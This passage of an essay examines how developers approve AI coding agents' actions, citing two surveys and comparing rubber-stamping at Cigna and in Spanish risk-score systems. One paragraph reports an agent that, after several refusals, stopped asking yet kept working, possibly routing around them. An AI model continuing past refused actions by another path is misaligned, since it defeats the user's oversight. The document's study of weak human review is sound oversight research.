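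Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The odds were still 2.8 times as high after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who rely more heavily on agents both hear about more problems and get more approval prompts, in ways the adjustment doesn't capture. A company shouldn't expect much from a training course that consists of frightening examples, though these figures don't show that warnings make people careless.

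The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully.

In their survey, Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of development activity and safeguard and found no reliable link between giving agents more freedom and using more safeguards in any of them. Such a link would be expected if experienced users had replaced approval with other safeguards. Greater freedom was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 combinations. However, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and the researchers leave open whether those who watch more closely read prompts less closely.

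Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so few could check afterwards what the agents had done. There seems to be demand for this, since 57.9% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity.

### Why attention fades

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

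The wording of a question makes a large difference, though. When the researchers asked about attention more generally, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. People may sincerely believe they are careful while skimming individual requests.

They also say they check riskier requests more carefully, with 76.6% doing so for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges and 63.6% for unexpected requests. Nearly a quarter say they would never let an agent delete anything. If people behaved as they describe, even someone who approves most requests automatically would carefully read the request to delete the backup volume. But Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An ordinary engineer has more to lose than the testers and is probably more careful than they were, but less careful than the survey answers suggest.

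The interviews help explain how the decline happens. One participant had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything the agent produced. The first two might read more carefully if the software asked less often, but the third needed more time, which changing the approval screen would not provide.

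Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that tools that learn from past decisions could turn a temporary lapse into a standing rule. If an engineer has approved 30 deletions in a row, the software may infer that they want deletions approved automatically, when they may have approved the last 20 because they were tired. It would be safer to ask the engineer, at a quiet moment, which deletions they want to permit.

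Refusals can be ambiguous too. One participant refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the participant couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. An engineer who refuses to delete the backup volume probably also wants to stop the agent from setting the backups to expire, but the agent can't tell that from the refusal of one command. The researchers suggest letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

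Both studies rely on self-reports. People forget, and few like to admit that they approve requests unread. Neither sample was random. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about standing rules, so a developer who permits safe commands in advance and reads every other request could look more careful than one who is prompted for every command and skims the harmless ones. Approving a familiar request without close review can also be reasonable.

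### Insurance claims and risk scores

People approved automated decisions long before AI agents existed, and in some cases we know how long each approval took. Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

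Cigna's PxDx system checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the treatment appropriate. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Former employees said the doctors didn't see the patients' records. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the system was built to speed up payment.

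These records are much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than a 97% approval rate. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even working eight hours a day for 40 days and doing nothing else, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Nobody could have read the files in that time, whether or not the denials were justified. Anthropic could make its figures more informative by publishing how long users take to respond to different kinds of prompts, although a short command takes far less time to read than a medical record.

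Cost explains much of this. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims was cheaper. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A proper review would have cost more than it saved. Under the cost rule for asking a person, Cigna should have paid the claims, but it chose to deny them without that review.

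Appeals were unlikely to correct many mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One patient, himself a doctor, needed seven months and an outside reviewer to overturn the denial of a $350 blood test. The courts haven't yet decided whether the process was lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a class action go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides were still gathering evidence, and the existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

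Official risk scores are a less clear case. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to suffer it again. Officers can raise the score if they see a greater danger, but a 2014 study cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) found that they left it unchanged 95% of the time. Officials gave the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In Catalonia's prisons, staff confirm scores from RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether inmates will reoffend. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* said staff decisions match the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

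Agreement this high is ambiguous in the same way as Claude Code's approval rate. It is also harder to interpret for VioGén because the police officer interviews the woman and enters her answers. The score therefore partly summarises what the officer already knows, and the officer's own judgement should often match it.

In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Low scores were therefore not safe to rely on, but the review doesn't show how often officers should have overruled them, because if most women receive low scores, many of the killings will come from that group even when the scores are fairly accurate. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers question the system less as their workload grows, and found it unclear who is responsible for the final level of protection. The 95% figure describes the older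 system, since Spain announced a major overhaul in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

Official data from 2014 imply that about 38% of all inmates received a medium or high risk score from RisCanvi and didn't reoffend. If staff changed at most 5% of all scores, they could have corrected at most roughly one in eight of these. But staff couldn't know who would reoffend, and an inmate who didn't may still have been a real risk, so many of the scores they left unchanged may have been reasonable.

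An engineer approving an agent's actions has some advantages over these reviewers. The engineer can look up facts, while the loan officer, police and prison staff had to judge predictions. The engineer's own company would also lose the data after a bad approval, whereas Cigna gained when its doctors approved denials and the patients bore the cost. But a deleted volume may be gone for good, and an insurer can still pay a denied claim after an appeal. The agent's requests also vary more than Cigna's denials, so a habit of approving that is harmless for test volumes can carry over to a very different command.

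Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. A company that ranks its engineers by how quickly they clear agents' requests would give them a similar incentive not to read the requests.
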